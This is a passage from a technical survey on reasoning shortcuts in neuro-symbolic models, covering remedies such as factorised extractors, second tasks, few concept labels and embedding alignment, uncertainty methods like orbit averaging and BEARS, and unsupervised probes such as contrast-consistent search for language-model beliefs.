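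Adding reconstruction to entropy made the logic tensor network less reliable. Its digit score fell to 38.1, with a standard deviation of 16.7. In the run that Marconato and colleagues show in detail, the network classified the odd digits correctly but used a shortcut for the even ones. Andolfi and Giunchiglia also conclude that reconstruction and entropy work only in limited settings and fail on harder benchmark tasks.

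### Results on real driving scenes

Marconato and colleagues also tested the entropy objective on BDD-OIA, the set of real dashcam images, and compared DeepProbLog with a network that learns concepts from labels but does not use the traffic rules.

| Model and training | Actions (F1) | Concepts (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog, action labels only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| With entropy | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| With concept labels | 68.2 | 60.5 |
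| With concept labels and entropy | 68.3 | 61.7 |
| Concepts learned from labels alone, then combined with the rules | 64.8 | 60.3 |
| Network without the rules, with concept labels | 70.8 | 62.1 |

The entropy objective raised the concept score by 8.7 points, about two fifths of the gain from concept labels, without lowering the action score. It also reduced the standard deviation of the concept score across runs from 6.2 to 0.3. However, for some actions the model still mapped every true combination of concepts to a single learned one. The improvement could come from less collapse in other parts of the task, or from concepts whose true frequency happens to be near one half, and we can't tell which from the scores alone.

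For rare concepts, the entropy term rewards models that report the concept too often. According to the data set's published counts, a person is the reason to stop in only 163 images, or about 1%. A correct detector for this concept has an entropy of less than 0.1 bits, while a model that reports a person in half of the images reaches the maximum of 1 bit.

Even with concept labels, no model scored much above 60 on concepts, and the labels did not prevent the collapse for left turns. In many images where a left turn was allowed, the annotators had marked the concepts that would permit it as absent, and every version of DeepProbLog learned to report them as absent.

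## What does break the tie, and what it costs

The proof that a relabelled extractor scores as well as the original assumes that the rule is symmetric, that the model can express the relabelled extractor, and that the relabelling does not change the rest of the objective. A remedy has to make one of these assumptions false. Each remedy in the table does so by adding information that the inputs, the task labels and the original rule do not contain.

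| Remedy | Premise it removes | Information it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Read each concept from its own part of the input | The model can express the relabelled extractor | Which part of the input contains which concept |
| Train on a second task | The rule is symmetric | Answers under a different rule |
| Label some concepts | The objective cannot tell the names apart | True concept values |
| Take names from a pretrained model | The objective cannot tell the names apart | The captions that the model learned from |
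| Match a representation whose meaning is known | The objective cannot tell the names apart | How the named concepts resemble one another |

### Restricting the extractor

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues measured how often near-optimal models learn shortcuts, with and without a factorised extractor. The tasks were the parity of three bits and the addition of two digits, and the training data included every combination of concepts. For each system, they trained models from different random seeds until 30 of them had a likelihood of at least 0.95, so poor training could not explain the wrong concepts. The table gives the share of models that learned a shortcut.

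| Task and extractor | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, unrestricted | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Parity, factorised | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Addition, unrestricted | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% |
| Addition, factorised | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The 82.9% figure must come from a different number of runs, because no whole number of models out of 30 gives that percentage. Thirty runs without a shortcut would, on their own, be compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%. The theory also predicts zero here, because a single digit reader has only one grounding that gives every sum correctly, whereas an unrestricted network that receives both digits at once has about 5 × 10⁷⁸.

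The zeros for parity depend on the factorised models using one network for all positions, a detail given in the appendix. The same encoder processed both digits, and a single linear layer processed all three bits. Reversing every bit preserves parity only when the number of bits is even, so with three bits the correct grounding was the only one the shared layer could use to get parity right. Separate networks would have allowed three wrong groundings as well as the correct one, so with ordinary random starting weights about three quarters of the factorised models should have learned a shortcut.

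Factorisation is easy for handwritten digits because each one comes as a separate image. In a street scene, the objects have to be separated first. Marconato and colleagues note in their overview that this requires either bounding boxes, which data sets seldom include, or a pretrained detector, whose mistakes then enter training. Their driving experiments used a pretrained detector to process the images, but the concept network then predicted all 21 concepts from the same list of 2,048 numbers.

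Boxes would not solve the driving example. A single network that classifies the contents of each box as a pedestrian or a red light can still swap the two names in every box, because the rule requires the car to stop for either. To prevent the swap, the developers would have to provide concept labels that identify which boxes contain traffic lights.

### Adding a second task

An extractor that serves several tasks has to satisfy all their rules at once, so only the symmetries that all the rules share remain. For example, the shift by 5 in the task with even and odd digits maps 2 and 8 to 7 and 3, which also add up to 10. But 2 × 8 = 16 and 7 × 3 = 21, so a model that also had to predict products could not use the shift.

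Marconato and colleagues tested this remedy on a smaller task with three pairs of digits: 0 and 1, 0 and 2, and 1 and 3. The sums alone allow one wrong reading, in which 0 becomes 1, 1 becomes 0, 2 becomes 1 and 3 becomes 4. This reading turns (1, 3) into (0, 4), which has the correct sum, 4, but a product of 0 instead of 3. The products alone allow other wrong readings. The model can exchange 1 and 3, and it can read 2 as any digit because 2 is only multiplied by 0. Only the correct reading gives both the right sums and the right products.

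The table shows F1 scores averaged over ten runs, with the answer score before the slash and the digit score after it.

| Training task | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic tensor network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum only | 68.1 / 0.0 | 99.5 / 0.0 | 67.4 / 0.0 |
| Product only | 100.0 / 37.6 | 100.0 / 76.1 | 98.1 / 78.1 |
| Sum and product | 100.0 / 99.8 | 100.0 / 99.8 | 98.3 / 98.3 |

The semantic-loss network gives the clearest evidence of a shortcut on sums, because it answered almost perfectly but read no digit correctly. The other two systems also got many sums wrong, so shortcuts do not fully explain why they read no digits correctly. When trained only on products, the semantic-loss network and the logic tensor network never read a 2 correctly, which fits the gap in the product rule. When trained on both tasks, all three systems learned the digits.

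The choice of second task matters. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues return to the training set with two examples, a 4 and a 5 that sum to 9 and a 3 and a 2 that sum to 5. They add a second label for whether the first digit is larger than the second. This excludes the shortcut they started with, but a model can still read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1, which preserves both sums and both comparisons.

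They recommend the product instead and state that only the correct reading then fits, but four readings still do. A sum and a product together determine two numbers but not their order, so a digit reader can still exchange 4 with 5, 2 with 3, or both. The experiment with three pairs avoids this problem because its pairs overlap. The digit 0 appears with both 1 and 2, so the model can only read it as 0, and the other digits follow. For the training set with two examples, the sum, the product and the comparison together leave only the correct reading.

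In the driving example, the ambulance rule would work as a second task. If the light is red and the crossing is empty during an emergency, a model that exchanges the two concepts would classify the red light as a pedestrian and wrongly predict "stop". The developers would need recordings of emergencies with such scenes, and the correct action for each. Collecting answers to a second task can be expensive, and it may not be obvious which natural task removes every shortcut. Developers also can't always add a constraint to the original rule instead. For example, changing the rule for addition would make it a different operation.

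### Labelling a few concepts

Concept labels break the tie directly, and sometimes a few are enough. Takemura and colleagues calculated how many a learner needs if the grounding is one-to-one. In their setting, a label settles how the model reads a whole class of images, such as all pictures of a 3. The learner can choose each question after seeing the earlier answers. If each answer is one of r values, q answers can distinguish at most r^q groundings. With N groundings still possible, the learner therefore needs at least

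$$\lceil \log_r N \rceil$$

labels. It never needs more than the number of classes that the groundings read differently, because labelling all of those settles everything.

Their example is the task with the digits 0 to 3 in which the images of 0 and 3 add up to 3, and so do the images of 1 and 2. Eight one-to-one groundings fit, and log₄ 8 = 1.5, so the learner needs at least two labels. Two are also enough:

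1. The learner asks about the image of 0 and learns that it is 0. The image of 3 must then be 3, which leaves two of the eight groundings. They differ in the order of 1 and 2.
2. The learner asks about the image of 1 and learns that it is 1. The image of 2 must then be 2, and only the correct grounding is left.

A learner that chooses its questions less carefully might ask about the image of 3 second. That label would add no information, so the learner would need a third. Takemura and colleagues therefore suggest asking about the class with the most different readings across the remaining groundings. To do this, the learner needs a list of those groundings, which can be hard to compute.

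One label is enough for the shift by 5, for the rotations in counting modulo 3, and for a shared reader that may have reversed its bits. In each case, every wrong grounding misreads every value, so any label rules it out. But if a rule allows all renamings of ten digits, the learner needs nine labels, although the formula gives a minimum of seven. With eight, it could still swap the two unlabeled digits.

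An extractor that can be any function needs more labels because it can treat each combination of concepts separately. The 2023 paper by Marconato and colleagues gives the count. If n_y combinations produce the label y and ν_y of them have concept labels, the number of groundings is

$$\prod_y n_y^{\,n_y-\nu_y}.$$

For three-bit parity, labelling one combination reduces the number of groundings that preserve parity from 65,536 to 16,384, and only labels for all eight combinations reduce it to one. If reconstruction or another objective also enforces a one-to-one grounding, six labels are enough, three for each parity, because the fourth combination of each parity can then map to only one remaining combination. With 21 yes-or-no concepts there are about two million combinations, too many to label one by one.

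Takemura and colleagues also built a repair program that searches for a shortcut, picks a class the shortcut misreads, fixes that class to its correct reading, and searches again. They compared this greedy method with random repair on eight benchmark tasks, allowing collapses as well as relabellings and stopping after 100 rounds. The table shows how many readings each method had to fix.

| Task | Classes or concepts | Greedy repair | Random repair |
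|---|---|---|---|
| Exclusive-or of two bits | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Addition with digits 0 to 4 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Addition with even or odd pairs | 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Systems of equations | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Patterns of coloured shapes | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Objects in 3D scenes | 8 | failed | 7.1 on average, in 80% of runs |
| Driving, real images | 21 | 21 | failed |
| Driving, synthetic images | 21 | failed | failed |

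The arithmetic tasks needed one or two fixed readings. For the real driving images, the greedy method fixed all 21 concepts, so the rule did not reduce the number of labels needed. The same was true of the coloured shapes. These tasks contained only a few artificial examples, so a full training set might need fewer fixed readings.

Takemura and colleagues attribute the failure on synthetic driving images to weak constraints, which leave so many groundings that fixing each reading removes too few. But as they describe the greedy method, each round fixes a new reading, so all 21 concepts should be correct after 21 rounds. The failure may have more to do with the program, or with how it represented the task, than with any limit on what labels can achieve.

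All these counts apply only if training fits the rule and the labels perfectly. DeepProbLog's training did not do so in the task with even and odd digits when it had only the labels for 4 and 9.

Developers can also use a few labels after training to rename the concepts. Suppose a shared reader separates 0s from 1s with 98% accuracy but may have reversed the names. Checking it against one correctly labelled image has a 98% chance of showing whether the names are reversed, and a majority vote over three images raises this to 99.9%. In their overview, Marconato and colleagues warn that renaming works only if the model has recovered the true concepts, apart from their order and the names of their values, so it cannot repair a collapse. Objectives that discourage collapse are therefore more useful when combined with renaming, since they can leave the model with concepts that need only a few labels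 to correct.

### Names from pretrained models

A vision-language model, which learns from images and their captions, can supply concept labels without a human annotator. Developers ask it whether each photograph shows a pedestrian and train the extractor on its answers. The model's training captions used "pedestrian" and "red light" for different things, so its labels distinguish two concepts that the driving rule treats alike. Marconato and colleagues consider it an advantage that such models learn from a vast range of data, but warn that the labels can add substantial noise to training.

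How much the errors matter depends on their pattern. Suppose the pretrained model confuses pedestrians and red lights at random in 20% of the scenes that contain either one or the other. An extractor with the correct names then matches 80% of the labels, and one with the names swapped matches 20%, so the labels still strongly favour the correct names.

Systematic errors are more harmful. Suppose the pretrained model always mistakes a pedestrian at a crossing for a red light. An extractor that copies this mistake still makes the car stop, so the error can't be detected from the action labels. If the model instead mistakes brake lights for red traffic lights, the copied error sometimes makes the car stop when the correct action is "go", and training penalises it. Training with the rule can correct only errors that change the rule's output. To find the others, developers need some concept labels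 that they trust more than the pretrained model's.

### Structure in the data

Concepts differ in how they relate to one another, and these relations can identify them without any matched examples. Suppose a collection of texts covers three topics. One model places sport and medicine at a similarity of 0.5, medicine and law at 0.3, and sport and law at 0.1. A second model has three unnamed groups of texts, X, Y and Z, with similarities of 0.3 between X and Y, 0.5 between Y and Z, and 0.1 between X and Z. Only one matching preserves all three numbers: X is law, Y is medicine and Z is sport. In general, a relabelling σ goes undetected only if

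$$S_{\sigma(i)\sigma(j)} = S_{ij}$$

for every pair of groups i and j, where S is their similarity. If medicine were equally similar to sport and to law, those two topics could change places.

Research on text embeddings shows that this can work on a large scale. An embedding model turns a text into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, and gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. Two such models generally use incompatible coordinates, but developers can easily learn to translate between them from pairs of vectors for the same texts. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a method that learned a translation without such pairs. It received a million passages embedded by one model and a million different passages embedded by another.

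The vec2vec method trains networks to translate vectors between two models in both directions. They are trained so that translated vectors look like real vectors from the other model, a vector translated there and back returns to where it started, and similarities between vectors are preserved. To test this, Jha and colleagues translated the vector of a new text and checked whether the nearest of 8,192 candidates was the other model's vector for the same text. They tried all 20 directions among five text models. In six directions, the untranslated vectors already matched at least 99% of the time, so translation was hardly needed. In the other 14, the untranslated vectors matched almost none of the texts, while the translated vectors matched between 82% and 100%.

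A simpler method, *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025), suggests that this success comes from similarity. It sorts each model's vectors into 20 groups and computes how similar the groups are to one another. An algorithm then looks for the matching of groups that brings the two tables of similarities closest together, as in the example with three topics. Because a single attempt is unreliable, the method repeats this 30 times and uses the results to fit and refine a linear map between the two spaces. With about 26,000 texts per model, it matched 96% to 100% of new texts. It took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, compared with one to seven days on a graphics processor for vec2vec.

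Both methods worked under favourable conditions. The two models saw different texts, but all the texts came from the same collection of questions and Wikipedia answers. Outside these conditions, vec2vec was much less reliable:

- On medical records, the 14 difficult directions had between 1% and 60% correct matches.
- Between text models and CLIP, a model trained partly on images, the share ranged from 0% to 72%.
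- For one pair of models, vec2vec matched only 1% of texts when it had 10,000 vectors from the first model, against 81% with 50,000.
- For the same pair, the share fell to zero when Jha and colleagues removed the objective that preserves similarities, and also when they removed the objective for translating there and back.

Training was also unstable, so they selected the best of several runs. Dar's method was steadier, but for one pair of models it sometimes converged to a worse solution, with about 90% of matches correct.

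The poor matching on medical records may be due more to similarity among the records than to a wrong translation. In one direction, the average similarity between the translated vector and its target was 0.87 on the original kind of text and 0.85 on medical records, but the share of correct matches fell from 95% to 8%. If many records resemble one another, a small error is enough to produce the wrong match. For concepts, this suggests that structure may identify a broad category more reliably than a fine distinction within it.

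Neither study trained a concept extractor with a rule, and the ordinary objective for such an extractor doesn't include similarities between concepts. Developers would have to add a term that compares the learned concepts with a representation whose meaning they already know. Vec2vec also depends on such a representation. It uses the structure of the data to match the two models' spaces, and its user can learn what each region of the second model's space means by embedding any text with that model.

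The approach also needs enough concepts with distinct relations. Two values, such as heads and tails, have only one similarity between them, and swapping the values leaves that similarity unchanged.

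## What a model can still report honestly

Without the extra information that these remedies supply, a model cannot learn which grounding is correct, but its output can still show which concepts are in doubt. *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of Their Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2024) sets the goal of a model that predicts the task labels well, is confident only about concepts that shortcuts do not affect, and needs no expensive concept labels. In the paper's driving example, such a model is confident when it sees a green light, but gives "pedestrian" and "red light" equal probability when it sees a pedestrian.

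### Why the probabilities should be equal

Suppose a model has narrowed an image down to one orbit, and let q(c) be the probability it gives to member c. Relabelling by a symmetry σ changes neither the rule nor the task labels, so a report based only on them should satisfy q(σ(c)) = q(c) for every σ. Any two members of the orbit are related by some symmetry, so if the orbit has k members, each must have probability 1/k.

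Equal probabilities also limit the penalty for a wrong guess. If a model assigns 98% to the wrong one of two readings, it leaves 2% for the true one, and its penalty under the logarithmic score is 5.6 bits. With an equal split, the penalty is 1 bit whichever reading is true. Developers with outside evidence, such as a known frequency, have a reason to depart from the equal split.

### Orbit averaging

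Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf obtain equal probabilities from an ordinary trained model without retraining it:

1. Find the group G of symmetries from the rule. For larger rules, this means encoding the rule as a graph and running a standard program that finds the graph's symmetries.
2. Run the trained extractor once on the input.
3. Relabel its output with each symmetry in G and average the results.

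In symbols, the averaged output is

$$\bar p(c \mid x) = \frac{1}{|G|} \sum_{\sigma \in G} p(\sigma^{-1}(c) \mid x).$$

By the invariance proof, each relabelled copy gives every task label the same probability as the original. Averaging the copies therefore doesn't change the label probabilities or the label accuracy.

The table applies the method to the earlier exclusive-or example, with a group that contains only the identity and the double flip.

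| Bits | Extractor's output | Relabelled output | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| (0, 1) | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| (1, 0) | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| (1, 1) | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Label 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The averaged output is still 80% confident that the bits differ, but it gives each bit an even chance of being 1.

How much information the average gives about the concepts depends on the group. A shared digit reader trained on sums modulo 10 can only be correct or shifted by 5. For images of a 3 and a 4, its averaged output is split between (3, 4) and (8, 9), which excludes eight of the ten pairs with that label. If the extractor can be any function, the orbit contains all ten pairs, and the average gives no information beyond the task label.

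Averaging also removes useful distinctions. Suppose a model separates 0s from 1s but swaps their names. One concept label is enough to correct the names, but the model's averaged output gives both digits the same probabilities. Developers should therefore keep the original output and use the average only for reporting.

### Why independent predictions cannot hedge

Many systems predict each concept independently, because this makes the sum over combinations much easier to compute. Suppose the exclusive-or label is 0, so the bits are both 0 or both 1. Let a and b be the predicted probabilities that the first and second bit are 1. The label is certain only if the two unequal combinations have no probability:

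$$a(1-b) = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad (1-a)\,b = 0.$$

The only solutions are a = b = 0 and a = b = 1. Setting a = b = ½ gives each of the four combinations a probability of ¼, so the correct label gets a probability of only ½. Independent predictions therefore cannot represent "both 0 or both 1" without making the label uncertain.

Van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues proved more generally, in *On the Independence Assumption in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2024), that independent predictions satisfy a constraint with certainty only if the concepts predicted with certainty already guarantee it. For example, if the constraint is that a red and a green light are never on together, the model must be certain that one of them is off, even if the image doesn't show which. In the driving example, a model that gave pedestrians and red lights a probability of ½ each would give "go" a probability of ¼ when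 the car must stop.

In *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption*, van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues (2025) give an example of an exception, a rule that returns the first bit and ignores the second. A model can then be certain of the first bit and give the second any probability. They consider such rules of little practical use.

Faronius and Dos Martires (2025), in *Independence Is Not an Issue in Neurosymbolic AI*, disagree that independence is a problem. In their experiments, independence helped learning, and they attribute the earlier criticism to a non-standard loss that omits negative examples. Van Krieken and colleagues reply that the test problem in those experiments had no shortcuts. Its rule was that two digits, each 0 or 1, are not both 1. Pairs that break the rule show the network what a 1 looks like, and the other pairs then determine the 0s.

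The results support each side on a different kind of problem. On that rule, models that predicted each digit independently identified 99.9% of digits, while a network that chose directly among the four combinations identified only 69%. On exclusive-or, 11 of 20 independent models learned the reversed digits with high confidence.

A more expressive network is not enough by itself. Under the usual loss, a network that predicted the second bit based on its own prediction of the first still settled on a single interpretation of exclusive-or. Van Krieken and colleagues then trained it with a loss that favors equal probability for all combinations with the correct label. Its calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.55 to 0.10. But on the rule without shortcuts, the new loss lowered digit accuracy from 99.9% to 88.8%, probably because it pushes the network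 toward uncertainty even where the data can determine the answer.

### Ensembles and diffusion models

An ensemble averages the outputs of several models. If one model reads an image pair as (0, 1) and another as (1, 0), their average gives each reading a probability of ½ and still gets the label right. Averaging makes the concepts depend on each other, so each model can predict its own concepts independently of one another.

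Chance does not guarantee a balanced ensemble. Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf divided their 20 models of digit parity into two ensembles of ten. One was evenly split between the two conventions and had a calibration error of 0.005. In the other, six models had flipped the bits, so the ensemble was about 60% confident in the wrong reading and had a calibration error of 0.589.

BEARS, the method of Marconato and colleagues, trains models one after another, rewarding each for concept predictions that differ from the ensemble's average and for spreading its own predictions. On the benchmark task with digits 0 to 4, BEARS reduced DeepProbLog's calibration error on concepts from 0.69 to 0.37, while an ordinary ensemble reduced it only to 0.64. On real driving scenes, BEARS reduced it from 0.84 to 0.58. Training time grows with the number of models, but five to ten were enough in these experiments.

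In the digit task, ensembles also have an advantage over orbit averaging. Both shortcuts are collapses, so there is no symmetry to average over, but an ensemble can still represent uncertainty between a collapse and the correct reading.

*Neurosymbolic Diffusion Models* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) uses a single model that starts with every concept hidden and reveals some at each step. Later predictions depend on the values already revealed. For two bits that must be equal, the model can set the first to 0 or 1 with equal probability and then copy that value to the second. Predictions within a step are independent, so existing methods for computing with the rule still work.

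Since the true concepts are unknown, training uses candidate concepts drawn from the model, favouring those that fit the task label. The model then learns to restore some of these concepts after they are hidden, and to predict the label. An entropy term encourages it to cover all the combinations of concepts that fit. On the digits from 0 to 4, the best-calibrated version had a calibration error of 0.05, against 0.37 for BEARS. On driving scenes, BEARS was slightly better.

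### The experiment with merged digits

Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf compared these methods on their task with merged digits, where the label identifies 0 but does not distinguish 1 from 2, or 3, 4 and 5 from one another. The table gives averages over 20 random seeds, except for BEARS, which is averaged over four ensembles of five models. The "equal-probability loss" is the one that van Krieken and colleagues used for exclusive-or.

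| Method | Training epochs | Label accuracy | Calibration error on 0 | Calibration error on 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 4 | 0.996 | 0.002 | 0.588 |
| Base model with orbit averaging | 4 | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.013 |
| Equal-probability loss | 4 | 0.995 | 0.004 | 0.054 |
| Diffusion model | 4 | 0.993 | 0.008 | 0.049 |
| Diffusion model, longer training | 40 | 0.997 | 0.002 | 0.021 |
| BEARS, best setting | 20 | 0.997 | 0.007 | 0.102 |
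| BEARS, stronger push for diversity | 20 | 0.678 | 0.656 | 0.185 |

Orbit averaging cut the error on the ambiguous digits to 0.013 without changing label accuracy. However, the methods were not given the same information. Orbit averaging received the true symmetry group, and the equal-probability loss received the matching sets of digits. BEARS and the diffusion model used the rule only to predict labels and had to learn the ambiguity through training.

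The scoring also gives orbit averaging a low error almost automatically, because a tie among k digits counts as 1/k correct. An equal split that includes the true digit therefore has no calibration error. A low error does not mean that the model can identify the digits. If the five ambiguous digits are equally common, a model that splits its probability equally is right half the time on two of them and a third of the time on the other three, or 40% overall.

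### When the group is wrong

Zhapa-Camacho and Hoehndorf also averaged the same 20 models over incorrect groups.

| Digits treated as interchangeable | Label accuracy | Calibration error on 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2; 3, 4 and 5 (true group) | 0.996 | 0.013 |
| 1 and 2 only | 0.996 | 0.379 |
| 0, 1 and 2; 3, 4 and 5 | 0.835 | 0.009 |
| All six digits | 0.478 | 0.022 |
| 0 and 3 only | 0.842 | 0.537 |

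A group that is too small leaves the model overconfident on some digits but does no other harm. A group that mixes digits with different labels lowers label accuracy, which developers can check without concept labels. Calibration error does not reveal this mistake, since one of the oversized groups had a lower error than the true group. It also cannot detect a model that has learned nothing. On the parity task, a factorised model trained with the equal-probability loss gave every bit a probability of about ½. Its calibration error was 0.016, about as low as with orbit averaging, but its label accuracy was 50%.

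Label accuracy does not reveal one way in which a symmetry group can be too large. Swapping the two digits preserves every sum, so averaging over that swap leaves accuracy on digit addition unchanged. But a shared digit reader trained on every sum can already tell which image shows a 3 and which shows a 5, and averaging would discard that information. The group should include only symmetries that the architecture and training data do not rule out.

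### What the uncertainty is good for

Developers can use a model's uncertainty to choose which concepts to label. Marconato and colleagues tested this on the patterns of coloured shapes, starting with ten labelled red squares and then requesting labels for the objects whose concepts were most uncertain. With BEARS, DeepProbLog exceeded 90% concept accuracy after 50 requests. Ordinary DeepProbLog levelled off at about 75%, no better than choosing objects at random, because its confidence is a poor indicator of which concepts are wrong.

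A model can also avoid giving an explanation it cannot support by listing the alternatives. For example, the driving model can explain a stop as "a pedestrian, a red light or both" instead of "a red light". *Concise and Logically Consistent Conformal Sets for Neuro-Symbolic Concept-Based Models* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2026) shows how to attach a guarantee to such a list. The method uses held-out examples with task labels to set a threshold, so that the set of labels above it includes the true label at least, say, 90% of the time. It then lists every combination of concepts that leads to a label in the set. If the rule is correct and new inputs resemble the held-out ones, the list contains the true combination at least 90% of the time.

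This guarantee requires no concept labels, but the lists can be long. Bortolotti and colleagues shorten the lists by intersecting them with sets built from the concept predictions, but calibrating those sets requires concept labels.

Probabilities for single images do not show that their errors are linked. If a shared reader may have flipped both bits, and each of a thousand images gets a probability of ½, then either nearly all the readings are right or nearly all are wrong, rather than about 500 being right. This is because the doubt is about one naming convention that all the readings share. Repeating the measurement with the same model does not reduce the risk.

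Marconato and colleagues point out in their overview that awareness does not reduce the number of shortcuts. In the ambulance example, suppose a model gives "pedestrian" and "red light" equal probability whenever either one appears alone. If it stops whenever a pedestrian is reasonably likely, it will not drive at a pedestrian. But it will also stop at every red light with an empty crossing, so it cannot use the emergency rule.

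To do better, the model needs information that distinguishes pedestrians from red lights. Song and Hoehndorf (2026), in *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, add outside knowledge to training by giving less weight to implausible combinations, such as a red and a green light both being on. They found that this helps only if the knowledge resolves an ambiguity that the task labels leave. A statement that pedestrians and red lights seldom appear together would not help the model tell them apart, because swapping the two leaves the statement unchanged.

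Even useful added knowledge can influence a model only while it is still undecided. Song and Hoehndorf's objective divides the total weight of the combinations with the correct label by the total weight of all combinations. If the model puts all its probability on one combination with the correct label, both totals equal that combination's weight, so the ratio is 1 however implausible the combination is.

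## Finding what a language model believes without labels

A language model learns to predict text, and it often repeats mistakes that are common in its training data. Its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text, may still separate true statements from false ones. If developers could read that distinction, they could check answers that no person can verify. Several methods attempt this without labels by looking for a way to sort statements into "true" and "false" that obeys simple rules of logic.

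A method that uses only the rules of logic may separate true statements from false ones but swap the names, calling every true statement false. It may also find a different distinction that obeys the same rules, such as whether a person mentioned in the text agrees with the statement.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, introduced contrast-consistent search, or CCS. It turns each yes-or-no question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and then takes three steps:

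1. The language model processes both texts, and developers record its activations at the end of each.
2. They subtract the average activations of all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. This removes most of the effect of the final word itself.
3. They train a probe, a small classifier that turns a weighted sum of the activations into a score between 0 and 1. The language model does not change.

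Let p⁺ be the score of the "Yes" text and p⁻ the score of the "No" text. The loss for one question is

$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term is zero if the two scores add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. A probe that scored everything at 0.5 would satisfy this term, so the second term favors confidence by penalizing the pair unless at least one score is low. The method's answer to a question is yes if the average of p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ is above 0.5.

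CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, averaged over five models and ten data sets. Asking the models directly and correcting for any overall bias toward one answer gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels gave 83.7%. A CCS probe trained only on Amazon reviews averaged 71.8% across the data sets, so it had probably learned more than a quirk of those reviews.

### Exchanging true and false

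Exactly one of a statement and its negation is true, so CCS is a form of the exclusive-or task in which every pair has the label 1. The readings (1, 0) and (0, 1) both fit that label. Reversing the signs of a probe's weights and constant changes every score p to 1 − p, which swaps true and false throughout.

| Scores (p⁺, p⁻) | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
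| Exchanged: (0.1, 0.9) | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| (0.8, 0.1) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Exchanged: (0.2, 0.9) | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

If the two scores add up to 1, the exchange only swaps them, and the loss stays the same. Otherwise the loss can change, because the confidence term rewards scores near 0 but not scores near 1, and so favours low scores in general. A probe that had to give every text the same score would have its lowest loss, 0.2, at a score of 0.4. At a score of 0.6, its loss would be 0.4.

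This preference is unrelated to truth, since (0.2, 0.9) may well be the right answer. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) removed the preference by squaring the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ instead. The exchange then leaves the loss unchanged for every pair of scores, so all three premises of the symmetry argument hold exactly.

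Burns and colleagues knew that the loss does not identify which group of statements is true. For each test set, they computed the accuracy under both assignments and reported the higher figure, which uses one bit of information from the test labels. Reported accuracy therefore cannot fall below 50%, and coin flips on a test set of 400 questions would average about 52%. In practice, a few labels can determine which group is true, as they can for a digit reader with reversed bits. At 71% accuracy, a majority vote over 13 labelled questions identifies the true group about 95% of the time.

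Burns and colleagues also describe a way to choose the direction, in principle, without labels. Suppose the probe puts two statements in different groups. One is then true and the other false, so joining them with "and" gives a false statement, and joining them with "or" gives a true one. The group containing the "and" statement is therefore the false group. This works because "and" is not symmetric under the exchange of true and false, which makes it behave like "or". The first premise then fails, as it does when developers add a suitable second task. But the probe has to remain accurate on compound sentences, and the test cannot distinguish truth from a consistent person's opinion, because such opinions also follow the rule for "and".

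### Any feature can satisfy the loss

Farquhar and colleagues proved that the ambiguity goes far beyond swapping true and false. Their first theorem covers any yes-or-no feature h of the questions, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters. If the probe gives the "Yes" text the score h and the "No" text the score 1 − h, the scores add up to 1 and one of them is 0, so both terms of the loss are zero. With 1,000 questions, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of answers, and each has a probe with the lowest possible loss.

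The second theorem starts from any trained probe, however imperfect, and any desired set of answers. On each question where the probe's answer differs from the desired one, a new probe replaces each of the two scores with one minus that score. The new probe therefore gives the desired answers, and its total loss is the same because the replacement does not change the corrected loss on any question. Swapping true and false is the special case in which every answer is reversed.

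These theorems allow the probe to be any function. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a linear probe may be unable to express many of the alternatives and that training may not find them. A linear probe can reverse all its answers at once, but it can reverse an arbitrary subset only if the activations happen to separate that subset from the rest. This restriction gives less protection when there are few questions, because a linear probe that reads more activations than there are training texts can fit almost any set of answers on those texts.

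To test which features a linear probe finds easily, Farquhar and colleagues planted features in the text. They trained each probe from 50 random starting points, mostly on activations from Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters.

In the simplest experiment, each film review had either "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to its end, after the word "positive" or "negative". All the unsupervised methods classified the original reviews well, but with the extra words their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, the level of guessing. Many of the CCS probes instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with 100% accuracy. Others did not, although the probes differed only in their starting weights.

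In a more realistic version, the text said that a character called Alice thought the review was positive or negative, with her opinion again chosen at random. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion regardless of the review. Farquhar and colleagues note that the probe may only detect whether the final word repeats the word Alice used, which would explain the result equally well. Exactly one text in each pair repeats her word, so repetition is as consistent across the pair as truth is.

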